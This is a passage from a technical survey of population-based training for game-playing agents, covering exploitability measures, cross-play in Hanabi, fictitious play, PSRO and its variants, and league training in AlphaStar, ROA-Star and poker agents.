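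Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. When one agent beats all the others, only results against that agent affect the scores. The weights can also change abruptly. Two evenly matched agents may share the weight equally, but any edge for one gives it all the weight. With a few hundred noisy games per pair, chance alone could cause such a change. The equilibrium also covers only the agents in the pool, so the champion correctly ranked first among the ten policies even though its exploitability was 0.4.

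### Opponents and settings kept out of training

Results against training opponents can be misleading because a policy may have learned their particular habits. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a three-a-side game of maritime capture the flag. Language models repeatedly rewrote strategy programs of 500 to 1,700 lines and kept the versions that scored best. The researchers ran each method three times and tested the final programs in 20 games against each of ten opponents, five used during development and five held back.

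| Method | Win rate, familiar opponents | Win rate, unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78.0% | 34.2% |

ShinkaEvolve would have come first if only familiar opponents had counted. FAMOU, the team's own method, adds each new champion to the set of test opponents and gives extra weight to the hardest one to beat. It also checks promising programs over more games, so the larger pool may not be the only reason for its better result, and the comparison did not equalise the amount of computation each method used. The held-out opponents were all hand-written programs, and none had been designed to beat FAMOU.

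Li and colleagues tested programs against ten fixed opponents and in a round robin of 1,800 games. The programs came from three methods, FAMOU, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, each used with two language models. In the round robin, FAMOU with the stronger model had the highest average, 69.8 per cent. OpenEvolve beat ShinkaEvolve head to head when both used that model, although it scored lower against the fixed opponents. Li and colleagues also report that scores from three games per opponent had almost no correlation (0.11) with scores from 20 to 40 games, so a cross-play matrix built from only a few games may be mostly noise.

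Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) point out in *MAESTRO* that an opponent may be dangerous only on certain maps. Their example table gives a policy's regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible result, against three opponents on four maps. Pairing the map and the opponent with the highest average regret gives a regret of 0.4. The highest regret for any pair is 0.6, and it occurs on one of the two maps with the lowest average. A tester who averages over maps before looking for the worst opponent would miss this pair.

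MAESTRO is a training method that looks for such pairs and practises on them. Samvelyan and colleagues tested it in round robins against agents from other methods, on human-designed maps kept out of training. They used ten training runs per method in a laser-tag game and five in a car-racing game with Formula 1 tracks. MAESTRO's agents did better than the other methods' agents in both games. They also did better than specialists trained directly on the test maps, in a comparison on four laser-tag maps and three racing tracks. These results are against other trained agents and do not include a test against an exploiter trained to beat a frozen MAESTRO agent.

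MADRID, the method Samvelyan used to search for weaknesses in the football policy TiZero, also varies the setting, but keeps the policy fixed. One weakness it found involved the offside rule. MADRID measures regret against a set of reference policies, so it cannot detect a mistake that all of them also make.

An agent can do well in unfamiliar settings and still be easy to exploit. When the best Pokémon agents played with a team they all knew, the agent trained on one team beat the agent trained on 30 teams in 92% of games. With four teams that neither had trained on, the 30-team agent won 67% of games. It generalised better, but its exploiter still beat it in about 100% of games.

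### Cross-play between partners

The same matrix can test whether policies work well together. In a cooperative game, the diagonal shows how well each policy does with the partner it trained with, and the gap between the diagonal and the other cells shows how much of that success depends on conventions only those partners share. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the diagonal carries no information because a policy playing against itself always averages zero.

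Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured the gap in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they give a limited supply of hints about colour or number. The researchers trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs with three seeds each. The starting method, SAD, was the best reinforcement-learning method for the game at the time.

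| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with the other eleven agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores barely distinguish the four methods. The SAD agents had developed codes that only their own partner understood. In one cross-play pair, the first agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play discourages such codes by shuffling the colours separately for each player during training, so a code based on particular colours stops working. Card prediction trains the agent to judge whether each of its cards is playable. Hu and colleagues also trained a population of agents, but this did not produce high cross-play scores in Hanabi.

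Cross-play scores also depend on the choice of test partners. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board-game club to play with two bots, the best one trained with Other-Play and a leading self-play bot. The self-play bot scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in random seed, close to its 23.99 with itself. With people it averaged 9.15, while the Other-Play bot averaged 15.75. A cross-play test that varied only the seed would have made the self-play bot look like a good partner for strangers.

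In a later, narrower test, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) found that cross-play between seeds was enough. For *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, they trained Other-Play agents for the cooperative game Yokai with 22 variants of the training code and eight seeds each, then dropped the eleven variants that played poorly even with themselves. Among the rest, pairs of agents from the same variant scored 4.89 on average and pairs from different variants scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. But all the agents used Other-Play, which is designed to prevent arbitrary conventions, so the result may not hold for other methods or for human partners.

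Other-Play's advantage also shrinks with more players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with themselves, 17.36 in groups from three separate runs, and 12.18 in groups that included a bot trained to imitate human players.

### Weaknesses that no member of the pool can use

Within-population exploitability is never higher than true exploitability, because the worst opponent in a pool can do no more damage than the worst possible opponent. Adding members to the pool never lowers it. The gap can be large even when the pool is varied. The best one-team Pokémon agent won at least 17 per cent of its games against each of the ten other agents, and 96 per cent against one of them, a human imitator. After that imitator was trained for three million steps, the agent could hardly ever beat it.

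Repeated rock-paper-scissors gives the extreme case. A program that makes no random choices could do well against all 43 competition entries and have a within-population exploitability close to zero. But an opponent that ran a copy of the program could predict each move and win all 1,000 rounds.

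## How is a population of policies built and turned into one strategy?

Self-play can cycle through the same strategies because each new policy replaces the last. Population methods instead store policies during training, add new ones that beat the stored ones, and set a meta-strategy, which is the probability of playing each policy.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each new policy is a best response to the average of all the earlier ones. Suppose a learner starts with rock in rock-paper-scissors. The best response is paper. Against an average of half rock and half paper, paper gains 0.5 a game and is again the best response. The average is now one third rock and two thirds paper, against which scissors does as well as paper, and the learner switches to scissors. It later switches to rock, then back to paper, and never settles on one move.

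The average of the learner's policies does settle. If the learner switches as soon as another move does equally well, the average of its first n policies has an exploitability of exactly 1/n.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) notes that a later version of the method has similar convergence guarantees even when the best responses are only approximate.

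Averaging takes some care in games with several moves. Suppose one poker policy always reaches a certain decision and never bluffs there, while another reaches it a quarter of the time and always bluffs. A player who tosses a coin before each hand to choose between them will arrive at that decision four times as often with the first policy as with the second, and so will bluff there 20 per cent of the time, not 50. In general, let λ(π) be the probability of choosing policy π, and x(π, s) the probability that π's own actions lead to situation s. The averaged policy then takes action a in s with probability

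[sum over π of λ(π) × x(π, s) × π(a | s)] / [sum over π of λ(π) × x(π, s)]

### Neural fictitious self-play

Heinrich and Silver adapted this procedure to neural networks as neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). Each agent trains two networks. A best-response network learns to beat the opponents' average play through reinforcement learning. An average-policy network learns to imitate the best-response network's past behavior, using a random sample from all of training so far. Each situation therefore appears in the sample about as often as the agent reached it, which gives the weighting the formula requires.

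Each agent uses its best-response network in a tenth of its games and its average policy in the rest, because if the agents always played their average policies, the best-response networks would produce no behaviour to imitate.

In Leduc poker, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06. Exact fictitious play needs about 1,000 passes through the whole game to reach that level. Training diverged when the imitation network learned only from recent behaviour. Heinrich and Silver also trained an ordinary reinforcement learner, with a second network to record its average policy, but neither its latest policy nor its average came close to equilibrium. They attribute this to the training data, which came entirely from games the learner played with its own greedy policy and so covered a narrow range of situations. Averaging the policies of an arbitrary self-play run is therefore not enough to approach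 equilibrium.

In limit Texas hold'em, NFSP lost between 14 and 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the top three programs from a 2014 competition, whereas a player who always folds loses 750. That is a good result for a program without expert knowledge, but close matches between poker bots are weak evidence of how exploitable they are, as the local best response later showed. In these matches, NFSP also always took its average policy's most likely action, which removes the randomisation that protects an equilibrium policy from exploitation.

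### Double oracle

Fictitious play gives every old policy the same weight, even one that no longer matters. Double oracle instead finds an equilibrium of the game in which players may use only the stored policies, then adds a best response to that equilibrium, chosen from all policies in the full game. The table shows its steps in rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock.

| Population | Equilibrium within the population | Exploitability | Best response to add |
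|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Paper | 1 | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 | None |

Adding paper to a population that contains only rock does not lower its exploitability. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium strategy of the two-policy game is to always play paper, which scissors always beats. Exploitability falls only when the population contains all three policies.

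Exploitability can rise as the population grows. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where scissors doubles the stakes, it rises from 1 to 2 before reaching 0, because scissors wins two points from paper. Stopping training after the second policy would leave a more exploitable strategy than the initial one.

With exact best responses, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game, because each round either adds a new strategy or ends the process because no strategy improves on the current mixture. But it may have to add every strategy first, as *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) illustrates with rock-paper-scissors. The paper also cites evidence that equilibria in many longer games use relatively few strategies.

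### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues extended double oracle to games too large for exact best responses. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), stores whole policies and trains each new one by reinforcement learning:

1. Play the stored policies against one another and record the average results in a payoff matrix.
2. Compute a meta-strategy from the matrix.
3. Train a new policy, drawing its opponent from the meta-strategy at the start of each game.
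4. Add the new policy to the population, play the games needed to complete the matrix, and return to step 2.

Step 3 is the attack on a frozen victim again, except that the victim is now a mixture of policies.

Several older methods are special cases of PSRO that differ only in the meta-strategy. If the meta-strategy puts all its weight on the newest policy, PSRO trains against that policy alone and cycles forever in rock-paper-scissors. Weighting all policies equally gives fictitious play, and using the equilibrium of the payoff matrix gives double oracle.

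In Leduc poker, PSRO's exploitability fell faster than NFSP's at first, but NFSP's ended up lower. PSRO won more against fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that NFSP learns a more accurate average strategy for decisions late in a hand, while PSRO does better against weak play because each of its policies was trained to exploit a particular mixture of opponent policies.

### Choosing the meta-strategy

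The next table compares four ways of weighting a population that holds only rock and paper.

| Meta-strategy | Rock | Paper | Exploitability | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | Paper |
| Nash equilibrium | 0% | 100% | 1 | Scissors |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 20% | 80% | 0.6 | Scissors |
| Least exploitable mixture | 33% | 67% | 0.33 | Paper or scissors |

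The uniform mixture is half as exploitable as the equilibrium, but its best response is paper, which the population already has. The equilibrium would be a bad strategy to play, but training against it produces the missing move. A mixture that is useful to train against is therefore not always a good one to play.

Uniform weights need no payoff matrix, but they keep the learner practising against obsolete opponents. A Nash equilibrium needs the matrix, although a computer can find one efficiently in a two-player zero-sum game. However, it often gives many policies no weight, so the next policy gets no practice against them. Lanctot and colleagues warn that such a policy may generalise badly to situations the equilibrium never reaches.

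Projected replicator dynamics is their compromise. Let x(k) be the probability of policy k, u(k) its average payoff against the opponent's current mixture, and ū the average payoff of the player's whole mixture. The probabilities change at the rate

dx(k)/dt = x(k) × [u(k) − ū]

Policies that do better than average gain probability and the rest lose it, but no policy's probability may fall below γ divided by the number of policies. The table uses γ = 0.4, so rock keeps 20 per cent. This minimum means that some training time goes to weak opponents, and someone has to choose γ. In a parallel version of PSRO for Leduc poker, a γ of 0.4 gave the lowest NashConv, while 0.1 did best against fixed opponents.

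Anytime PSRO seeks the mixture in the last row, the one that does best against its most damaging opponent in the full game, not just in the population (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*). It trains that opponent while shifting weight towards the stored policies that do best against it. If training finds the most damaging opponent, exploitability cannot rise as the population grows, because every earlier mixture is still available. In the game where scissors doubles the stakes, the least exploitable mixture of rock and paper is 40 per cent rock and 60 per cent paper, with an exploitability of 0.4, compared with 2 for double oracle.

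There is also a theoretical reason to use information from outside the population. Zhang and colleagues proved that for any meta-strategy rule based only on payoffs within the population, there are games of every size in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy.

### Playing from a population

Once training ends, the simplest way to use the population is to draw one policy from the meta-strategy before each game. This requires storing every policy. If a player drew "always rock", "always paper" or "always scissors" and kept it for a whole 1,000-round match, an opponent who noticed would win almost every round.

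An opponent can sometimes work out which policy it is facing within a single game. In running-with-scissors, two players walk around a grid collecting items that stand for rock, paper and scissors, and then compare what they have. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris et al., 2022) found that a mixture of three policies, each specialising in one item, was exploitable here, although the same mixture can't be exploited in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. A later policy learned to watch what its opponent collected and then counter it. PSRO can fix this weakness only by adding policies that also observe and react.

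Playing only the newest policy would be simpler. Lanctot and colleagues tested this approach in a laser-tag game. They paired policies from separate training runs and measured what proportion of their combined reward the policies lost compared with when they played with the partners they had trained with.

| Map | Independent learners | Parallel PSRO, full mixture | Parallel PSRO, top policy only |
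|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 34% | 6% | 15% |
| Small 3 | 63% | 8% | 27% |
| Small 4 | 72% | 15% | 12% |

The mixture did better on two of three maps, and the top policy alone still did far better than independent learners. These figures measure how much policies depend on familiar opponents rather than how exploitable they are.

A second option is to distil the population into one network that imitates its average behaviour, as NFSP does throughout training. One network is easier to store and run, but any mistakes in the imitation become part of the final strategy.

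### One network for the whole population

A third option is to train a single network that can play as any member of the population. PSRO usually trains each new policy from scratch, so in simulated football each new policy would have to relearn how to run. Anyone running PSRO must also decide when to stop training each policy, which is difficult because, as Liu and colleagues note, a policy that has temporarily stopped improving looks much like a true best response. If training stops too early, a mediocre policy stays in the population permanently.

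Neural population learning (NeuPL) gives a single network an extra input, the mixture of opponents it should beat. With the equilibrium rule, for example, the fifth policy is the network's behaviour when that input is the equilibrium of the first four. All the policies keep training together, and the target mixtures change as the results change. Policies with the same target are identical, so the population grows only when a new policy becomes part of the equilibrium. In running-with-scissors, it levelled off at 12 distinct policies, even in runs that allowed more.

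A NeuPL population of up to eight policies beat PSRO populations of eight in this game, even when PSRO had twice as many training updates. Each side could choose the best mixture of its own policies, so the comparison shows which population was stronger but not how well either would do against a new exploiter.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues froze the equilibrium mixture of the first four or seven NeuPL policies and trained new opponents against it. Opponents that started from random weights failed to beat it despite long training, but those that reused the perception and memory parts of the NeuPL network learned to win. An exploitability test that used only random starts might therefore have missed the mixtures' weaknesses.

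A user who can guess which opponents are likely can give the network that guess as input, and the policy then adapts as it observes the actual opponent. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (2022) extends the approach from a fixed list of mixtures to any mixture of the policies. But the policy is a best response to the guess, so it may be easy to exploit if the guess is wrong. A player who wants protection from exploitation still has to draw the input at random from an equilibrium over the network's policies.

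Sharing a network also creates a problem, because training one policy can change another. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, show this with a game in which one player announces left, middle or right and the other scores by choosing something different. Against an opponent who always announces "left", the second player learns only what to do after "left". Its behaviour after "middle" or "right" can then change as the network learns other things, so later policies that train against it may never converge, because their opponent keeps changing. Their method freezes a copy of the network in each round, trains the new best response against that copy, and then teaches that response to the shared network while penalising changes to the older policies. If the best response and its transfer to the shared network were both exact, the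 method would be equivalent to a version of PSRO that is proven to converge.

### Imperfect best responses

PSRO stops when training finds no policy that beats the current mixture. However, the training may have got stuck before finding one, as happened with some of the attacks on Go programs.

Heinrich and Silver tested the effect of errors by adding random noise to the best responses in exact fictitious play. More noise gave worse results, but exploitability kept falling at every noise level they tried. This is only partly reassuring, because random noise varies from round to round, whereas a network that cannot recognise a certain kind of attack may miss it every time.

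Training also takes many games, so people are tempted to cut it short. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) reduces the number needed by recording one set of games between the current mixtures and using it to train both players' new policies. In Kuhn poker this worked nearly as well as ordinary PSRO. In Leduc poker its exploitability stopped falling at a higher level than ordinary PSRO's, because the recorded games contained too few of the moves a best response would need.

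The most successful version let each player try out its half-trained best response in the recorded games with probability δ = 0.5. This came close to PSRO's accuracy in Leduc poker with half as many training games. Replacing every tenth round with ordinary PSRO training closed most of the remaining gap.

Bighashdel and colleagues also proved that the final mixture is within ε + 2Rδ of equilibrium, where ε is the error in the best responses and R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. With δ at 0.5, however, the bound is at least R, and no player could gain more than R by switching strategies. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful at that setting, and the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

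### The cost of the payoff matrix

Bighashdel and colleagues count only the games used for training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, timed the whole procedure and found that most of the time went into filling the payoff matrix. With N players and M policies each, the newest policies add

M^N − (M − 1)^N

combinations to the matrix. For four players with ten policies each, that is 3,439 combinations. At 1,000 games per combination it comes to about 3.4 million games, compared with roughly 10,000 to train a best response. Two players with ten policies each need only 19,000 games by the same formula, rising to 199,000 with a hundred policies each. Which cost dominates therefore depends on the number of players, the size of the population and how hard the game is to learn.

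Simulation-Free PSRO builds a rough payoff matrix from the results of the new policy's training games instead of playing separate games. These results are partly out of date because the policy was still improving during those games, but Liu and colleagues argue that they are good enough to identify a weak member of the population. The method caps the population's size and removes one policy whenever a new one would exceed the cap.

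The policy with the lowest average may still be worth keeping, as pure paper was in the pool with the rock-paper-scissors champion. The method therefore sorts the policies into Nash clusters, the layers that Czarnecki and colleagues used to describe games, and removes the policy with the least weight in the bottom cluster. Removing policies at random or letting the population grow without limit made the results in Leduc poker clearly worse.

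PSRO took 2.6 times as long as the new method in Leduc poker, 1.8 times as long in a two-player version of the card game Goofspiel, and 6.2 times as long with three players. The new method also had the lowest exploitability in both two-player games, though in Leduc poker it was only slightly lower than that of a PSRO variant that rewards diversity. Liu and colleagues added the diversity reward to the method in Leduc poker and Anytime PSRO's way of setting the weights in Goofspiel. In the three-player game, where exploitability took too much computation to measure, they compared the methods by ratings from matches between them.

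Keeping only a rough payoff matrix for the remaining policies makes it harder to choose a final strategy, because PSRO normally ends by computing an equilibrium of the full matrix. Liu and colleagues list this and the choice of population size as open problems. A limit of 30 policies suited these games, but other games may need a different limit.

### Best responses written as code

A language model can also write the best response. In code-space response oracles, Hennes and colleagues kept PSRO's loop but had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce each new policy as a program, after reading the source code or a description of the opponents in the current mixture. In some versions, the model then revised the program based on its results. The most elaborate version used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves many variants of a program in parallel.

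After 20 rounds, they tested the final mixtures against the 43 competition programs for repeated rock-paper-scissors. The scores are points per 1,000-round match.

| Source of best responses | Average result | Worst average loss to any program |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with revision, given opponents' code | +160 | 38 |
| AlphaEvolve | +51 | 25 |
| Language model, told nothing about opponents | +135 | 614 |
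| Reinforcement learning (ordinary PSRO) | −109 | 423 |

Knowing the opponents mattered mainly for the worst case. Without that information, the language model still wrote programs that won on average, but at least one competition program beat them heavily. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training data probably included discussion of rock-paper-scissors strategies, which the reinforcement learner did not have. The last column is again only a lower bound on exploitability.

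In repeated Leduc poker, the AlphaEvolve mixture won an average of 110 against an opponent that always calls, while a near-equilibrium policy won 62. The mixture lost only 4.4 to the near-equilibrium policy. The test included just three opponents.

Hennes and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which opponents to show the model. Showing the five with the most weight generally worked better than showing every opponent above a minimum weight. They suggest that the equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest counter-policy, so a minimum weight leaves the model with only one opponent to study, and it writes a narrow program. They did not measure how often this happened, but the same thing happens in rock-paper-scissors when double oracle adds paper to rock and then trains against paper alone. Showing five opponents ensures that some older ones are included, much as the minimum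 probability does in projected replicator dynamics.

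## What have leagues of agents achieved in StarCraft and other large games?

StarCraft II is far larger than the games researchers usually use to test PSRO. Two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A player has about 10^26 possible actions at every step. DeepMind trained its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, in a league, which is a population of agents where some are trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

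### The loss to MaNa

In December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the program was a mixture of policies from a 14-day league. DeepMind drew a different policy for each game, so neither player could learn the habits of one opponent.

MaNa played a live rematch in January 2019 against a new AlphaStar policy, which had to move a camera around the map as humans do. When AlphaStar sent a large army to attack his base, MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base, and the whole army turned back to defend it. He flew the units away, waited for the army to leave, and came back. According to a column in The Escapist, AlphaStar responded the same way repeatedly, until MaNa had built an army strong enough to win.

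*AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft forum, gives the raids less credit and attributes the win to careful scouting and an overpowering army of Immortals, a strong ground unit. The two accounts are compatible if the raids gave MaNa time to build that army.

In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) considered three possible causes of AlphaStar's loss to MaNa in January 2019. He mainly suspected trouble with the camera and a training time of only seven days, rather than flaws that AlphaStar already had. But he found that AlphaStar had needed bursts of nearly 500 actions a minute or more to beat MaNa in December, while he could not confirm that any professional exceeded 450 in combat. Speed can make up for poor strategy, so AlphaStar's ten earlier wins were weak evidence of sound strategy, although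 DeepMind attributed them to better decisions.

### Main agents and exploiters

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the next version of AlphaStar, which had to view the map through a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds.

Every agent in AlphaStar's league starts as a copy of a policy trained to imitate human players on 971,000 recorded games. Random exploration would rarely find new strategies in StarCraft. For example, an agent that fights well with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, and would need thousands of well-chosen steps before aircraft improved its results. Training therefore also penalizes agents for straying from the imitation policy, and sometimes rewards main agents for following an opening from a human game.

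The league trains twelve agents at once. Each of the game's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg) has one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The league regularly saves frozen copies of these agents, called players, as opponents.

| Agent | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | Return to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | At fixed intervals | Never |
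| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or earlier versions if it wins less than 20% of the time | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | After every copy |
| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | After a quarter of copies |

A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in its victim, as the attackers on frozen Go programs do, but the victim keeps learning. The exploiter itself can be easy to beat, because only the main agents have to play well against everyone. Resetting exploiters to the imitation policy encourages them to find a different weakness.

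### Prioritised fictitious self-play

With the equal weights of fictitious play, an improving agent spends most of its games on opponents it has already mastered. In prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), agent A meets player B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / sum over all candidates C of f(P[A beats C])

The main agents normally use f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which gives the most weight to the opponents they find hardest. A larger p concentrates more games on those opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use f(x) = x(1 − x), which gives the most weight to opponents near their own level. The table shows how often an agent would meet each of four past players, using p = 2 for illustration.

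| Agent's win rate against the player | Equal weights | Hardest first | Own level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 25% | 3% | 40% |
| 40% | 25% | 26% | 60% |
| 0% | 25% | 71% | 0% |

Suppose an agent always beats 99 of 100 past players and always loses to the last, an exploiter. Its average win rate is 99 per cent. If opponents were chosen with equal probability, it would meet the exploiter in one game in a hundred. Under the hardest-first rule, it would play only the exploiter until it started to win some of those games. Vinyals and colleagues describe the rule as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result instead of the average. That worst result covers only stored players, so the rule depends on exploiters to add dangerous ones.

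### Comparing self-play, fictitious self-play and the league

The team tested the parts of the league in shorter training runs on one map, with Protoss against Protoss. They rated each agent against a fixed set of test opponents and recorded its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
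| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced an agent almost as strong as the best, but it could no longer beat some of its earlier versions. Fictitious self-play prevented this, but the agent learned much more slowly. Mixing self-play with prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) avoided both problems.

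None of these runs included exploiters. The next table shows the results after the team added them to the half-and-half mixture. Relative population performance is the expected result when two leagues play each other, each using its equilibrium mixture of members.

| League | Rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
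| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

A lead of 284 points corresponds to about three wins in four under the team's rating formula. The exploiters therefore made the main agents both stronger and harder to beat with a mixture of known strategies. However, the test opponents included 40 players from a full league, half of them league exploiters, which may have favoured agents that trained in a similar league. Neither measure tested the finished agent against a new opponent trained against it.

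Human data made an even larger difference. An agent trained without it had a rating of 149, below the game's built-in "very easy" bot (418), while an agent trained only to imitate human games reached 936. So much of the variety in the league came from people, and the method needs a large number of human games.

The full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. New main agents consistently beat old ones, which is good evidence that they were not cycling through the same strategies. As training went on, the main exploiters did worse, and the main agents improved against 17 separately trained, held-out strategies. Vinyals and colleagues took both trends as signs of growing robustness. But an exploiter can also fail because it searches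 badly for weaknesses, as some attackers of Go programs did.

### The ladder result

The team entered AlphaStar on Battle.net, the official online ladder, where it played 30 final games with each race. It won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. Its ratings with all three races were at Grandmaster level, the top league, and above those of 99.8 per cent of ranked players.

These games measured AlphaStar's strength against opponents who did not know whom they were playing. The matchmaking system chose the opponents, AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, and the team spread the final games over several accounts to avoid recognition. A player who found a weakness could not arrange a rematch to use it again. Vinyals and colleagues state that these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

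Published recordings of AlphaStar's games show signs of exploitable weaknesses. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds gun towers near the enemy base early in the game. They observe that AlphaStar rarely scouted, so it often did not know what its opponent was doing. Vinyals and colleagues had used the cannon rush as one of the strategies for training their held-out test opponents, but AlphaStar's improvement against those opponents overall did not make it safe from human players' cannon rushes.

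### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, a 2019 system for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, trained mostly against its current self and partly against past versions, without exploiters. This was closer to the mixture of self-play and past players than to the full league. According to Vinyals and colleagues, OpenAI Five defeated a professional team and 99.4 per cent of online players, though with simplified rules, a limited choice of characters and some hard-coded behaviour.

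Some teams nevertheless beat it more than once in its public games. Repeat wins are more informative about exploitability than the average result, because they suggest that a team had found a weakness it could exploit again. A second win could also come from skill or luck, so only a longer series against the same team would show which explanation is right.

### ROA-Star and exploiters with a set strategy

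Huang and colleagues, at Tencent, rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually stopped finding weaknesses. They suggest that, as the main agent improves, an exploiter that searches freely through all possible strategies becomes less likely to find one that works. If so, the exploiters' declining success, which Vinyals and colleagues had interpreted as robustness, could partly reflect weaker attacks.

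ROA-Star adds exploiters that each follow one human strategy until their next reset. Some start as copies of the main agent, take a strategy with which it already wins often, and refine the details of combat. Others start from the imitation policy and take a strategy that the main agent plays badly, which gives unusual strategies a chance to become strong enough to beat the main agent. An earlier system, TStarBot-X, varied its exploiters by starting them from different policies trained on human data.

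ROA-Star also learns to predict the parts of the opponent's base and army that it cannot see. Every 30 seconds it earns a reward if scouting has improved the prediction. In a test without the new exploiters, this raised the main agent's win rate from 22 to 52 per cent against a plan built around units that teleport short distances. The win rate rose by 6 to 10 percentage points against three other plans.

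The team trained both systems for ten days with the same computing resources. They then tested each main agent against every player from both leagues, with 100 games per pair.

| Main agent | Average win rate | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 70.2% | 1% |
| ROA-Star | 84.1% | 44% |

The averages differ by 14 percentage points and the worst results by 43. At least one player in the two leagues beat the rebuilt AlphaStar almost every time, giving it a worst result of 1 per cent. The rebuilt version had less training than the original and was limited to one race and one map, so this figure does not apply to the agent that reached Grandmaster level.

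Huang and colleagues also ran a test that the ladder could not provide. After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals, whom the team encouraged to look for weaknesses. It drew 10–10 with two of them and beat the third 12–8, but its win rate fell as the players learned more about it. They conclude that nobody found a strategy that reliably beat it. However, a win rate from 20 games has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and the attackers on Go programs needed far more practice than that. Because ROA-Star's win rate was falling, it is unclear how the professionals would have done over a hundred games.

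### Leagues in fighting games and poker

A trained exploiter is a harder test. Ding used one to test policies for the fighting game Street Fighter and found that policies from both league training and PSRO remained exploitable.

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) uses a league to train a poker agent to win more from weak players without becoming easy to exploit itself. The agent trains against a league of its highest-rated past versions, a wider store of past versions, and deliberately flawed opponents, including a "maniac" that nearly always raises and a "calling station" that never folds. Its network also takes a record of all earlier hands against the current opponent as input, so the agent can recognise the opponent's style and adjust to it.

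In Leduc poker, the agent won 1.10 big blinds a hand against the flawed opponents it had trained with and 1.16 against twelve others it had not encountered before. A version trained only in the league won about 0.5 against each group. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of earlier hands from the full agent, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52, so about half of its original winnings came from adapting during play.

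The agent came close to breaking even against a Nash equilibrium policy, which Murgoci and colleagues take as evidence that learning to exploit others had not weakened its basic play. But always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors also breaks even against the equilibrium, so the result does not show that the agent is hard to exploit. An agent that adapts may also have a weakness that a fixed one lacks, because an opponent could feign one style and then switch. The team neither measured how the agent copes with adaptive opponents nor trained an exploiter against it.

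## Does a more diverse population make a policy harder to exploit?

Tencent's ROA-Star league did better than Tencent's reimplementation of AlphaStar, partly by giving each exploiter its own strategy, which suggests that the diversity of opponents matters as well as their number. Other experiments support this, but the benefit depends heavily on how diversity is measured. By some measures, a population can become more diverse without becoming harder to exploit.

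### Diversity in results

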